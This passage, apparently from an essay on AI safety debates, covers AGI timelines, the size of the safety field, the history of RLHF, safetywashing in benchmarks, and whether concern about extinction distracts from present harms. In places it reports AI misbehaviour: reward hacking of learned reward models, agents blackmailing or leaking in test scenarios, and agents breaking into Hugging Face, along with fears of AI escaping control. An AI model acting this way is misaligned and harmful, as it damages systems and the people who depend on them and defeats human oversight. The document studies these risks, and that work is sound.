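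This is a strong point about AI that can do all jobs, but it is less reassuring about safety. A system that is superhuman only at AI research and computer security could still escape control, or help its owners take power, even if it could not replace doctors or managers.

Williams is sceptical of the speed and scale of change that the boldest forecasters predict. He expects AI to improve itself more slowly, have more uneven abilities and change the world more gradually. But he concedes that none of the arguments for this is decisive, and that the best of them aren't objections to the direction in which AI is heading. Sceptics should therefore admit that the bold forecasts could be right, and governments should take that possibility into account.

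### Which claims about distant AGI survive

The claim that AGI is hundreds of years away has become very hard to defend. In 2015, Andrew Ng gave translation as an example of something AI did badly, and language models now do it well. They still need far more text than a person does, as Ng pointed out, but they have proved theorems that no person had managed to prove. Anyone who still expects AGI to take centuries needs to explain what will hold up progress for that long.

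Etzioni's claim that anything more than 25 years away was "beyond the foreseeable horizon" has held up no better. Twenty-five years from his survey is 2041, and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, whose forecasts are fairly conservative, give a substantial chance of AGI before then. The idea that language models can't do original work has proved false, at least in mathematics.

More modest claims have survived. Models are still poor at judging which questions matter and whether their own work is good enough. Nobody has shown that success on problems a computer can check will carry over to the rest of a job. AGI could still be decades away if its definition includes physical work, or is so strict that one hard-to-automate occupation could delay it. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that firms and hospitals will take years to reorganize doesn't depend on the evidence about 2027.

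A median forecast of 2050 is still defensible, especially under a strict definition of AGI. But the argument for waiting depends on near-certainty that AGI won't come much sooner, and the evidence no longer supports that.

The next year or two should make it clearer who is right. If AI labour is the main cause of Anthropic's acceleration, other companies should speed up as they automate their own research, and METR's staff should start to find some AI-designed tests useful. If the main cause is extra computing power for experiments, progress should slow once companies can no longer add computing power so quickly.

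## What safety research takes from machine learning and gives back

Even if AGI may be near, critics can object that safety research holds machine learning back. How much it could hold the field back depends first on how many people work on safety.

### How large the field is

The *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that the equivalent of about 600 full-time people worked on technical safety research in 2025, up from 300 in 2022. Another 500 did non-technical work, such as policy, up from 100. The estimate is based on a list of known safety organizations, and the author later acknowledged missing some. Such a list also leaves out people who work on safety only occasionally, such as professors who write one safety paper a year.

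Counting papers makes the field look much bigger. Two leading conferences, ICLR and ICML, accepted 11,979 papers in 2026, and 999 of them (8.3%) were about AI safety. In 2019 the share at those conferences and NeurIPS was 0.3%, or nine papers. A language model sorted the papers by title and abstract, counting fairness and truthfulness separately from safety. The definition of safety is still fairly broad. Interpretability, alignment training and resistance to deliberately misleading inputs make up 61% of the safety papers since 2019, and plenty of people would study them even if nobody feared AGI.

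Most of these papers also come from outside the organizations that specialize in safety. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 with available full text, 150 had a confirmed link to a known safety organization, training programme or funder. At that rate, papers with such links make up about 1.3% of all accepted papers, though some links probably went unnoticed.

Money is harder to count. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) guesses that people who warn of doom have raised "perhaps close to (if not over) a billion dollars by now". He gives no breakdown, and it is unclear whether he includes the safety teams inside AI companies. Yann LeCun's company AMI Labs has reportedly raised the same amount by itself.

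### What machine learning would gain

Suppose that 2% of AI researchers work on safety. Suppose also that extra researchers bring diminishing returns, as in Ajeya Cotra's calculation, so that the pace of progress rises with the square root of the number working on capabilities. Moving everyone from safety to capabilities would raise the capabilities workforce from 98% of the total to 100%, so progress would be faster by a factor of

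√(100 / 98) = 1.01

That is a gain of 1%, which would bring ten years of progress forward by about five weeks. With the 8.3% share from 2026, the factor is √(100 / 91.7), or 1.044, and ten years of progress would arrive about five months early. The share of papers only roughly indicates the share of researchers, but the gain is small with any of the available shares.

These figures assume that all researchers contribute equally, but a few invent methods that thousands of others use. If safety attracts unusually able researchers, the average will understate what machine learning loses. The last column of the table assumes that each safety researcher would contribute as much to capabilities work as three ordinary capabilities researchers.

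| Share working on safety | Gain if they are equally productive | Gain if they are three times as productive |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3% (papers by specialists) | 0.7% | 2% |
| 2% | 1% | 3% |
| 8.3% (all safety papers) | 4.4% | 13% |

A gain of 13% would be worthwhile because it would save more than one year in ten, but it would require everyone who writes about safety to be exceptional and to agree to move. If the people behind the 8.3% also brought a matching share of computing power, the gain for researchers of ordinary ability would be about 9% instead of 4.4%.

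On this evidence, the claim that research is a zero-sum game, in which every safety researcher is taken away from useful technology, exaggerates a small loss. It also depends on safety research giving machine learning nothing in return, and the history of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) suggests otherwise.

### How RLHF works

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions and learns to take the ones that earn the most reward. Somebody has to write the rule that decides the reward. That is easy for a video game with a score but hard for a robot that cleans tables or scrambles eggs, and a badly written rule may reward something the programmer didn't want.

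*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) connected this difficulty to the fear that AI systems would pursue goals that differ from ours. The team came from OpenAI and DeepMind and included Dario Amodei. Their solution was to have the program learn the reward from people's choices.

1. The program acts, and a person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one.
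2. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving each clip a score.
3. Reinforcement learning trains the program to behave in ways that the reward model scores highly. People then compare clips of the new behaviour, and the cycle continues.

If the reward model gives the two clips scores of A and B, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is

e^A / (e^A + e^B)

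If two clips have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person prefers either one is 50%. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring clip a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. Chess ratings predict winners in much the same way. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit people's choices as closely as possible. The team also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because they sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better.

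Comparisons are useful for training programs toward goals that people can recognize but can't define. Almost anyone can tell which of two attempts looks more like a backflip, though few could write a formula for a good one. Christiano and colleagues used about an hour of such feedback to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Across their experiments, people judged less than 1% of what the programs did.

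The reward model only approximates human judgment, so a program can learn to exploit its mistakes. This is the same problem as reward hacking, except that a network learned the reward rule instead of a programmer writing it. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting new comparisons during training helped prevent it.

### From backflips to chatbots

Five years later, OpenAI's alignment team used the method on GPT-3, a large language model that was good at continuing text but bad at following instructions. When someone asked it in French for a story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece, it replied with more suggestions for stories.

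Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors to write examples of good answers and rank models' answers. They first trained GPT-3 to imitate the examples. They then trained a reward model on the rankings and used reinforcement learning to raise the scores it gave GPT-3's answers. They called the result InstructGPT.

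The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. That share fell to 71% when GPT-3 saw a few examples of good answers before each question, so careful prompting could provide some of the same benefit. The extra training took less than 2% of the computing power that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3.

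The comparison measured which answers the contractors liked, on the kinds of requests OpenAI's customers sent. The small model didn't know more than the large one. RLHF mainly made it easier for people to use abilities that GPT-3 already had. It also made some abilities slightly worse, including translation from French, a loss that the team called an "alignment tax". They reduced it by mixing some ordinary text prediction into the training.

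InstructGPT also invented facts about half as often as GPT-3 in tasks such as summarizing, where the answer should use only information from the text provided. But it usually followed harmful instructions, and when the team told it to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3.

OpenAI used much the same method to train ChatGPT, released in late 2022, and RLHF became a standard part of training chatbots. Developers have since begun using AI models as well as people to judge answers, sometimes against written principles such as the constitution that Anthropic uses to train Claude. In mathematics and programming, they often train models on problems whose answers a computer can check, which doesn't require preference judgments.

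Safety researchers deserve only part of the credit for RLHF. Christiano and colleagues cite many earlier attempts to train programs from human ratings, and any company selling a chatbot would have wanted one that followed instructions. Someone else would probably have developed the method eventually. But people worried about misalignment made it work on much harder tasks, and an alignment team then showed how valuable it was for language models. The method is so widely used that getting it even modestly sooner could make up for losing a percent or so of progress.

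### When safety work makes AI more capable

People who fear AGI can find this success alarming. If RLHF made language models useful to millions of customers, it also helped companies raise money to train bigger ones. On this view, safety research may speed up capabilities too much.

One response is to favour work that improves safety more than it improves general capabilities. Some researchers would instead advance capabilities for years because they expect a safety benefit at the end. Deep learning is too unpredictable for that to be a cautious plan, because a new method can make a decade of techniques obsolete while the gains in capability remain.

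The two kinds of work are difficult to tell apart because machine learning measures progress largely with benchmarks, and a model can score better on a safety benchmark just by being more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how often this happens. Many of them worked at the Center for AI Safety, which organized the 2023 statement on extinction, so the criticism came from within the field.

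They combined each chat model's results on a dozen capability tests into one score for general ability. Then they ranked the models by that score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings matched. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, 0% means they are unrelated, and a negative figure means more capable models tend to do worse on the safety benchmark. These are some of the results for chat models from 2024 or earlier.

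| What the benchmark rewards | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|
| Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| Giving answers that people would prefer | 79% |
| Avoiding social stereotypes | 29% |
| Resisting human-written tricks to get harmful answers | −31% |
| Not just repeating the user's opinion | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

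By comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. About half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with general ability, including those for alignment with human preferences, which RLHF is designed to improve. A company could therefore train a larger model and present the better scores as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing".

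It can happen through an innocent choice of formula. Suppose one model is 90% confident in every answer and gets 90% right, and another is 60% confident and gets 60% right. Both have perfectly realistic confidence. The Brier score, a common measure in which lower is better, is

(p − c)² + p(1 − p)

where c is the model's confidence and p is the share of its answers that are right. The first model scores 0.09 and the second 0.24, because the second term rewards accuracy. A third model that is 99% confident and gets 90% right scores about 0.10. It is overconfident, yet it easily beats the second model, whose confidence is perfectly realistic. Across language models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy. A measure based only on the first term had a correlation of 20.1%.

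A safety property can be important even if it correlates highly with capability. A medical chatbot should avoid misconceptions, but if larger models will do so anyway, safety researchers can do more good elsewhere. The study compares different models, so it can't show whether a particular technique makes one model safer without making it more capable. Ren and colleagues also conclude that alignment theory is a "counterproductive paradigm", which goes well beyond what correlations between benchmarks can establish.

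They suspect that some researchers describe capabilities work as safety work to please funders. If so, some of the researchers behind the 8.3% are already advancing machine learning, and moving them to capabilities would change little except how they describe their work.

### Whether safety improves by itself

Later studies confirm that safety benchmarks are hard to interpret. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. The models' rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to their capability than to their rankings on other tests of the same property. More capable models tended to do worse on the tests of privacy and unsafe behaviour.

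In one bias test, a model is told that Maria and John often go to the gym together and has to answer which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer "John" because it is prejudiced or just because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on the test correlated more strongly with reasoning than with other measures of bias. This accuracy score is often the only bias score that companies report for a new model.

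Tests of refusal were an exception. Models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often, and neither tendency simply followed from general ability. Developers have to find a balance between the two, because making a model more capable won't produce one.

Whether a safety benchmark for AI agents measures more than general capability can depend on how researchers calculate the score. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined four benchmarks using up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In one benchmark, a model reads records of what agents did and decides which were unsafe. A program that answered "unsafe" every time would score 0.69 on the main measure, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results. Scores on that measure were closely related to general knowledge, but the share of harmless records that a model correctly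 cleared was not.

Small samples can mislead too. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between two kinds of safety across seven models, which seemed to show a strong trade-off, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models. They also found that models with more general knowledge were somewhat worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, though that sample was also small.

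The review *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes preliminary findings that more capable models can be easier to attack or more likely to misbehave on their own. It also reports that adding safety instructions to the prompt usually reduces unsafe behaviour by only 5% to 10%.

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared nine models with their predecessors on 40 scenarios. The rate of misbehaviour fell for five models and rose for four. Among those four, it rose by about 15 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT and 23 for xAI's Grok.

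Developers evidently can't count on the next model to be safer, which is a good reason for separate safety research, especially on problems that get worse as models improve. It is a much weaker reason for work whose benefits would have come with a larger model anyway.

### Whether talk of doom enriched the companies

Gary Marcus says that people who warn of human extinction from AI are helping the companies they fear. He made the charge in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, said on television that humanity might not exist in five years. Marcus thinks a decade of such warnings has mostly made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful. He says investors put in billions more each time someone warns that AI will kill everyone, presumably because they think anything that dangerous must also be valuable. He adds that the safety research these people have sponsored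 has not produced a working solution to the core problem.

In *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*, Moriarty (2026) reports that Marcus called for more regulation of AI the following month. Marcus wants people to stop talking about extinction and deal with more realistic dangers.

Marcus's explanation of the investment is weak. Investment has grown alongside warnings of extinction, but investors could also see that the products were improving and selling. He offers no evidence of what they would have done without the warnings.

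A better argument for his conclusion comes from the companies' history. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive says concern about AI's risks led to the founding of the company. He hoped a careful company could succeed and push its competitors to be careful too, and he thinks this works best if the company is in the lead. He admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field", but believes the benefits outweigh this drawback. Someone who disagrees could say that concern about safety, by creating one of the leading AI companies, has contributed far more to capabilities than safety researchers could ever have taken away.

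Marcus has good reason to say that the core problem is unsolved. RLHF improves the behavior of today's chatbots, but it relies on people to judge which answer is better, which will be hard when a system understands its work better than they do. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic whom Marcus quotes, says the company does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

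This charge fits poorly with the complaint that safety holds machine learning back. If warnings about extinction brought billions of dollars into AI, that money funded a great deal of machine learning. Marcus objects that the money gave too much power to a few companies.

### The cost of slowing down

Safety concerns could set machine learning back much more through policy than by drawing a few thousand researchers into safety work. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on companies to slow the rate at which they make models more capable. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

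Amodei proposed three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each leading company with the same kind of access employees have. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from governments where the law now prevents such agreements. Democratic governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian ones. None of this would stop companies from training models. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reports that the heads of other large AI companies supported the call.

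Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too limited to reveal much about the dangers. He compares studying the dangers with those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believes that an extra year or two today, before models become critically dangerous, would give researchers time to greatly reduce the risk.

A delay of one or two years is several times the five months per decade that machine learning would gain from everyone who writes safety papers. Amodei expects AI to help cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and he writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right about the benefits, some people would die because of a delay, so a slowdown is worth it only if it prevents something worse.

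LeCun opposes the slowdown. 박 reports that LeCun responded to it in Seoul by saying that current AI isn't smart enough to control humanity and that an AI takeover belongs in science fiction. According to Constantin, LeCun has called Amodei "deluded". If LeCun is right that AI will keep improving gradually, a general slowdown would delay useful products for no good reason.

Agents that are better at hacking than the ones that broke into Hugging Face would be enough to cause the damage Amodei fears, even if they couldn't control humanity. Gradual progress helps only if people can fix each problem before the next system arrives, which is why he wants more time. LeCun's own comparison with jets also supports a form of pacing, because regulators must approve an airliner before it can carry passengers, and this sometimes takes years.

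LeCun still has a point about the evidence, because Amodei presents his forecast of 6 to 12 months as a worry and doesn't show how he arrived at it. A policy that could delay medical research by a year should be based on a better estimate.

Safety rules would also affect some developers more than others. Limits on the most powerful models would hardly affect a university group that trains small ones, and might even help it by slowing its richest competitors. Rules that applied to every model would burden the group much more, and Andrew Ng fears that large companies would use such rules to shut out smaller rivals.

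Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is suspicious of Amodei's plan for nearly the opposite reason. He thinks it leaves companies with too much control, and that Amodei is sincere but all his proposals benefit Anthropic. Banks accept government supervisors in their offices because the law requires it. If an AI company can choose its own evaluators, Karpf expects them to go easy on it. If they earn a fifth as much as the engineers at the next desk, they will eventually apply for the engineers' jobs, and if they earn the same, they will depend on people who have invested in the company.

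In November Amodei set out principles for legislation, including outside testing, embedded evaluators and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. He still considers a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable. Making the rules compulsory would answer part of Karpf's objection, but much would depend on who chose and paid the evaluators.

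## Whether attention to AGI draws attention from present harms

Dave Karpf suspects that Dario Amodei's proposals happen to suit Anthropic. Timnit Gebru's accusation covers the whole industry. In October 2026, after winning a Right Livelihood Award for her work on AI's harms and hype, she said that claims of existential risk are overblown and that "what is actually happening is regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control of the rules that should restrain it. According to Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she accused Elon Musk, Amodei and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, of marketing faulty systems as superintelligent and of lobbying to police themselves so that they wouldn't be liable under existing laws.

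Critics like Gebru start from harms that have already happened. In the 2010s, for example, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefits fraud, partly because of an algorithm that treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. Many families fell deep into debt. Better checks and a fair appeals process would have prevented much of this without any scientific breakthrough.

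In their 2023 Noema essay, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues give the fullest account of how talk of AGI might draw attention from present harms. They argue that people and institutions have limited attention. Governments pass only so many laws a year, researchers can study only so many risks, and people take cues from one another about what matters, so public discussion tends to settle on one subject. They compare a rogue superintelligence to an asteroid strike, which would be terrible but is so unlikely that the world sensibly spends little on preventing it. Stuart Russell's asteroid was already on course to hit Earth, so the two comparisons differ mainly in the assumed likelihood of disaster.

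Richards and colleagues think extinction is very unlikely because AI depends on people for power, chips and repairs. They argue that AI could do without people only after someone had automated everything from mining to chip factories, and that people could intervene at each stage. This is a reasonable argument about extinction, but AI agents can do enormous damage long before they can do without people. Richards and colleagues support some research on existential risk, such as work on detecting manipulative behaviour, and object only to making extinction a global priority.

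The complaint about distraction combines four claims, each of which needs different evidence: that talk of AGI makes the public care less about present harms, that it takes money and researchers away from work on those harms, that it steers regulation, and that it benefits AI companies.

### Public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such narratives draw the public's attention away from present harms. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people, all American except for 1,500 in Britain. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about AI's current harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in subject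 but not in tone.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how much it would matter. The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed people's ratings of present harms. If the headlines distracted people, the numbers should be negative.

| Rating of present harms | First study to ask | June 2024 study (4,800 people) |
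|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi planned 69 tests, and with so many, a few will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, only the +0.18 increase in concern was clearly different from zero. The −0.42 narrowly missed the usual threshold, so it deserves some weight, but the larger study didn't reproduce it. The figures from that study imply a 95% interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a fall as large as 0.42.

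People also thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. This is good evidence that a few alarming stories don't make readers forget about bias or lost jobs. Years of such coverage could have a different effect.

The experiment can't show what happens to funding or legislation. Participants could rate both dangers highly, but a foundation can't give the same million dollars to two charities, and a parliament can't spend the same afternoon on two bills. A few people also make those decisions, and they hear from lobbyists for months. Hoes and Gilardi chose what everyone read, so they couldn't test whether newspapers that print more about extinction print less about bias. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as open questions.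 It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can obscure documented harms.

People who want the public to demand AI regulation may have a practical reason to talk about present harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that warnings of extinction had not mobilized the public. Concern rose when the messages were about closer problems, such as jobs, relationships and mental health.

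### When one worry reduces another

The blogger Scott Alexander wrote *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?* in July 2021. He was responding to the economist Daron Acemoglu, who wanted people to worry less about superintelligence and more about what AI was already doing.

Alexander borrowed the distinction between complements and substitutes from economics. Having more of one good makes people want more of its complements, as with printers and ink, and less of its substitutes, as with tea and coffee. He thought worry about police brutality and worry about police faking evidence were probably complements, because each makes people more willing to believe that the police abuse their power. Worries about unrelated subjects, such as deadlock in Congress and new COVID variants in poor countries, hardly affect each other.

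Alexander found it odd that people so often say we should stop worrying about AGI because of AI's present harms, when nobody says we should stop worrying about nuclear war because of the civil war in Ethiopia. He asked readers whether they could think of any other pair of worries that people treat as substitutes.

There is at least one good example of concern about one problem drawing resources from others. In October 2025 Bill Gates argued that a doomsday view of climate change was diverting resources from better ways to improve lives in a warming world, and he wanted more attention to poverty and disease. Aid budgets don't grow just because donors find another good cause, so funding one project can leave less money for another.

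Alexander accepted that money might work differently from attention, but he thought the critics were wrong about who funded long-term AI research. The donors included Elon Musk and the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that tries to prevent existential risks. If they stopped funding AI work, Alexander argued, the fund would probably pay for work on pandemics or nuclear war, and Musk might build "a giant tunnel through the moon". He thought neither would give the money to research on algorithmic bias.

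The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi mostly support Alexander on public concern. His argument about money was sound for private donors in 2021, but governments and AI companies now pay for much more safety work, and they often pay for work on present harms too. Suppose a government institute has 100 staff, 30 of whom study bias. If fear of a catastrophe doubles the institute's size and the share studying bias falls to 20%, 40 people will study bias. If the share falls to 20% but the institute stays the same size, only 20 will. Whether that fear increases or reduces work on bias therefore depends on how much the institute grows, as well as on the share of staff who study bias.

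### Money and researchers

The limited evidence on charitable funding doesn't suggest that attention to AGI took money from work on present harms. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, three months after the statement on extinction, the foundation gave the group $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects. Nobody knows what these foundations would have given without the extinction statement, which may even have increased their funding by making AI a more prominent subject.

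Inside companies, work on present harms and work on AGI have both lost out to products. Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team in March 2023, while it was hurrying to put OpenAI's models into its software. Product launches were a greater threat to bias researchers at Microsoft than concern about extinction at OpenAI was. In May 2024 OpenAI broke up its own team for controlling superintelligence, and Jan Leike, who had helped lead it, complained that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products".

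*Mind the Gap!*, a study of co-authorship, counted 2,874 papers purely on safety, 2,959 purely on ethics and 609 on both at twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025. The similar totals are some evidence that neither field is depriving the other of researchers. However, three of the conferences specialize in these subjects and two of those concentrate on ethics, so the sample may overrepresent ethics.

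The two communities are less separate than the study's best-known result suggests. Although more than 80% of collaborations stay within one community, 51% of authors with at least two papers in the collection had done work that touched on both subjects. The study sorted papers by keywords, so some of these people may only have used a term from the other field, but the overlap still makes it hard to describe the communities as entirely separate.

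The study also found that the links between the fields depend on very few people, though mostly because scientific networks ordinarily include a few people with very many co-authors. The best-connected 1% of authors were on 58% of the shortest routes between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher, and the figure was still 53% when the team shuffled the field labels at random. The share of researchers with short connections to the other field is better evidence of separation. Within five steps from co-author to co-author, 16.9% of pairs from opposite fields were connected, compared with 21.5% under random labels.

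None of this shows whether researchers have moved from ethics to safety. To find out, someone would have to follow individual careers or ask new doctoral students what they would have studied otherwise.

### What governments did

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers both kinds of harm. It bans uses such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour and reading employees' emotions at work. It sets rules for high-risk uses, including software that chooses job applicants or decides who gets credit. It also requires the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which include losing control of a model.

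The European Commission's first proposal for the AI Act, in 2021, was mostly about particular uses of AI. Negotiators added the rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT had made such models famous. During the same negotiations, they also added a ban on reading emotions at work, which is useful evidence that the new rules did not displace other protections.

Critics can find better support in the code of practice that explains how companies should follow the rules for powerful models. The first draft, in November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks. The final version names four dangers that companies must always assess: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Companies must also consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for other systemic risks, but they have much more freedom to decide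 that discrimination isn't one. The short list does put catastrophic dangers ahead of bias, though the rest of the Act still covers bias.

The rules for high-risk uses have also been delayed, starting with a Commission proposal in November 2025. The Commission wanted simpler rules for businesses and said the technical standards weren't ready, but it didn't argue that extinction was more urgent.

At Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four discussions of risk covered catastrophic risks (misuse, unexpected leaps in ability and loss of control), and the fourth covered effects on society. The organizers said that other forums were better suited to problems such as bias. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports the House of Lords' later view that fears for human existence are exaggerated and must not distract policy makers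 from immediate problems, such as cyberattacks and the sexual exploitation of children.

One prominent critic, Arvind Narayanan, has changed his mind. He co-wrote the 2023 fast.ai essay, which argued that present harms should come before extinction. After Hoes and Gilardi's experiments came out in April 2025, he wrote that he had been "wrong about the distraction argument", according to the LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*. He had dropped the argument more than a year earlier.

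Narayanan distinguished between AGI distracting individuals from present harms and AGI distracting the groups that lobby governments, and he no longer believed that either was happening. He said that since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the safety and ethics camps had often benefited from each other's efforts, even though they were generally unwilling to work together. The order dealt with discrimination, fraud, privacy and jobs, and also required companies to report on their most powerful models. Narayanan still expects AI to change society slowly, so a new belief that superintelligence is near can't explain why he changed his mind.

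The LessWrong post makes the opposite accusation, that concern about present harms has hurt efforts to prevent extinction. It argues that by 2025 the administration and many in Congress disliked the word "safety" so much that it was hard to get them to listen, though they were very willing to discuss existential risk once someone had the chance to explain it. The renaming of the government's AI Safety Institute fits this account. Hoes and Gilardi's result can't confirm it, because they measured how existential warnings affect worry about present harms, not the reverse.

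Some politicians worry about both AGI and present harms. In 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders warned that AI could destroy tens of millions of jobs, and in 2026 he hosted a panel on its existential threat. Bender and Hanna (2026), in their podcast episode *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, treated the panel as the latest step in his descent into "doomerism". The panel could also be an example of concern about jobs leading to concern about existential risk.

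### Whether the talk serves the companies

Hanna and Bender argue that the promise of AGI helps companies avoid accountability while they collect billions from investors and taxpayers. Their clearest example of a promised benefit being used to excuse a present harm is Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who has suggested that people needn't worry about AI's carbon emissions because AGI will solve climate change. Anandi Hattiangadi, Julian Togelius and their co-authors worry about the same emissions.

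But Schmidt was promising benefits from AGI, while safety researchers mostly warn about its dangers. Hanna and Bender treat the promise and the threat as parts of the same myth, but the two often lead to opposite policies. They say the promise of AGI helped motivate the ten-year ban on state AI laws that the House of Representatives passed in May 2025. The ban would have blocked state laws against catastrophic risks as well as many laws against discrimination, and people from both camps opposed it. Amodei argued against it in the New York Times. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

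Lazar and colleagues make the charge more carefully. They point out that the industry leaders who signed the extinction statement were the people best placed to use AI to gain wealth and power, and that the rules they proposed would strengthen their position. They also argue that a malicious person using AI could do the same damage as a rogue system, and much sooner. If this is right, preventing a few companies from holding too much power matters whether or not AGI ever escapes control.

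Andrew Ng and Gebru both accuse companies of using fear to shape regulation, but Ng objects to rules that burden smaller competitors, while Gebru objects to companies regulating themselves. Both charges could be true of a company that wants strict rules for others and loose ones for itself, but a government that followed Ng's advice would regulate AI models less, and Gebru wants companies to face more liability. Her charge fits Amodei less well because he called for compulsory testing by outsiders, though Karpf's question about who would choose the testers still matters.

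Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, break the distraction argument into its premises and find its causal claims weak. One premise, which Gary Marcus also asserts, is that talk of extinction increases hype and investment. They offer a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the rapid development that followed made people worry about extinction. They agree that executives who resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves could distract from present harms. But executives can do that without mentioning extinction, as oil and tobacco companies did for decades.

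### Attempts to join the two agendas

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge argued in "Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI" (2019) that dividing the subject into near-term and long-term camps was a mistake. Problems with today's systems, such as decisions that nobody can explain, are likely to matter more as the systems become more powerful. The laws and institutions governments create for current AI will also affect how well they can deal with later systems.

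Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh looked for this overlap in "AI safety for everyone" (2025), a systematic review of several hundred papers on AI safety, most of them peer-reviewed. They found much work on practical problems with existing systems, such as models that are easy to fool or hard to understand. They concluded that people can do safety research without believing in existential risk, and that presenting the field as only about extinction puts off researchers who could help. The review shows that "safety" covers a wide range of work, but not that the same work is best for every danger. For example, a method that stops a model from misreading road signs may not help with a model that hides what it is doing.

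*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that present harms can make existential risks worse even if nobody builds AGI. For example, a country flooded with false information may respond badly to a pandemic. The paper proposes ways this could happen but doesn't estimate how likely they are.

*Mind the Gap!* has more practical suggestions. One is a shared benchmark that requires a model both to resist attempts to extract harmful answers and to treat different groups fairly, so that a developer can't improve one score by ignoring the other. Another is joint conference sessions that require technical researchers and social scientists to write papers together. Interpretability tools could help auditors find out why a model discriminates, and ethics researchers have experience involving ordinary people in decisions about whose values a system should follow.

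Even with any amount of money, some policies would help with one danger and make another worse. Richards and colleagues give the example of limits on releasing AI models openly. Such limits make sense if the main fear is that a system will spread beyond human control, but they make it harder for outsiders to examine models and easier for a few companies to dominate the market.

### When someone has to choose

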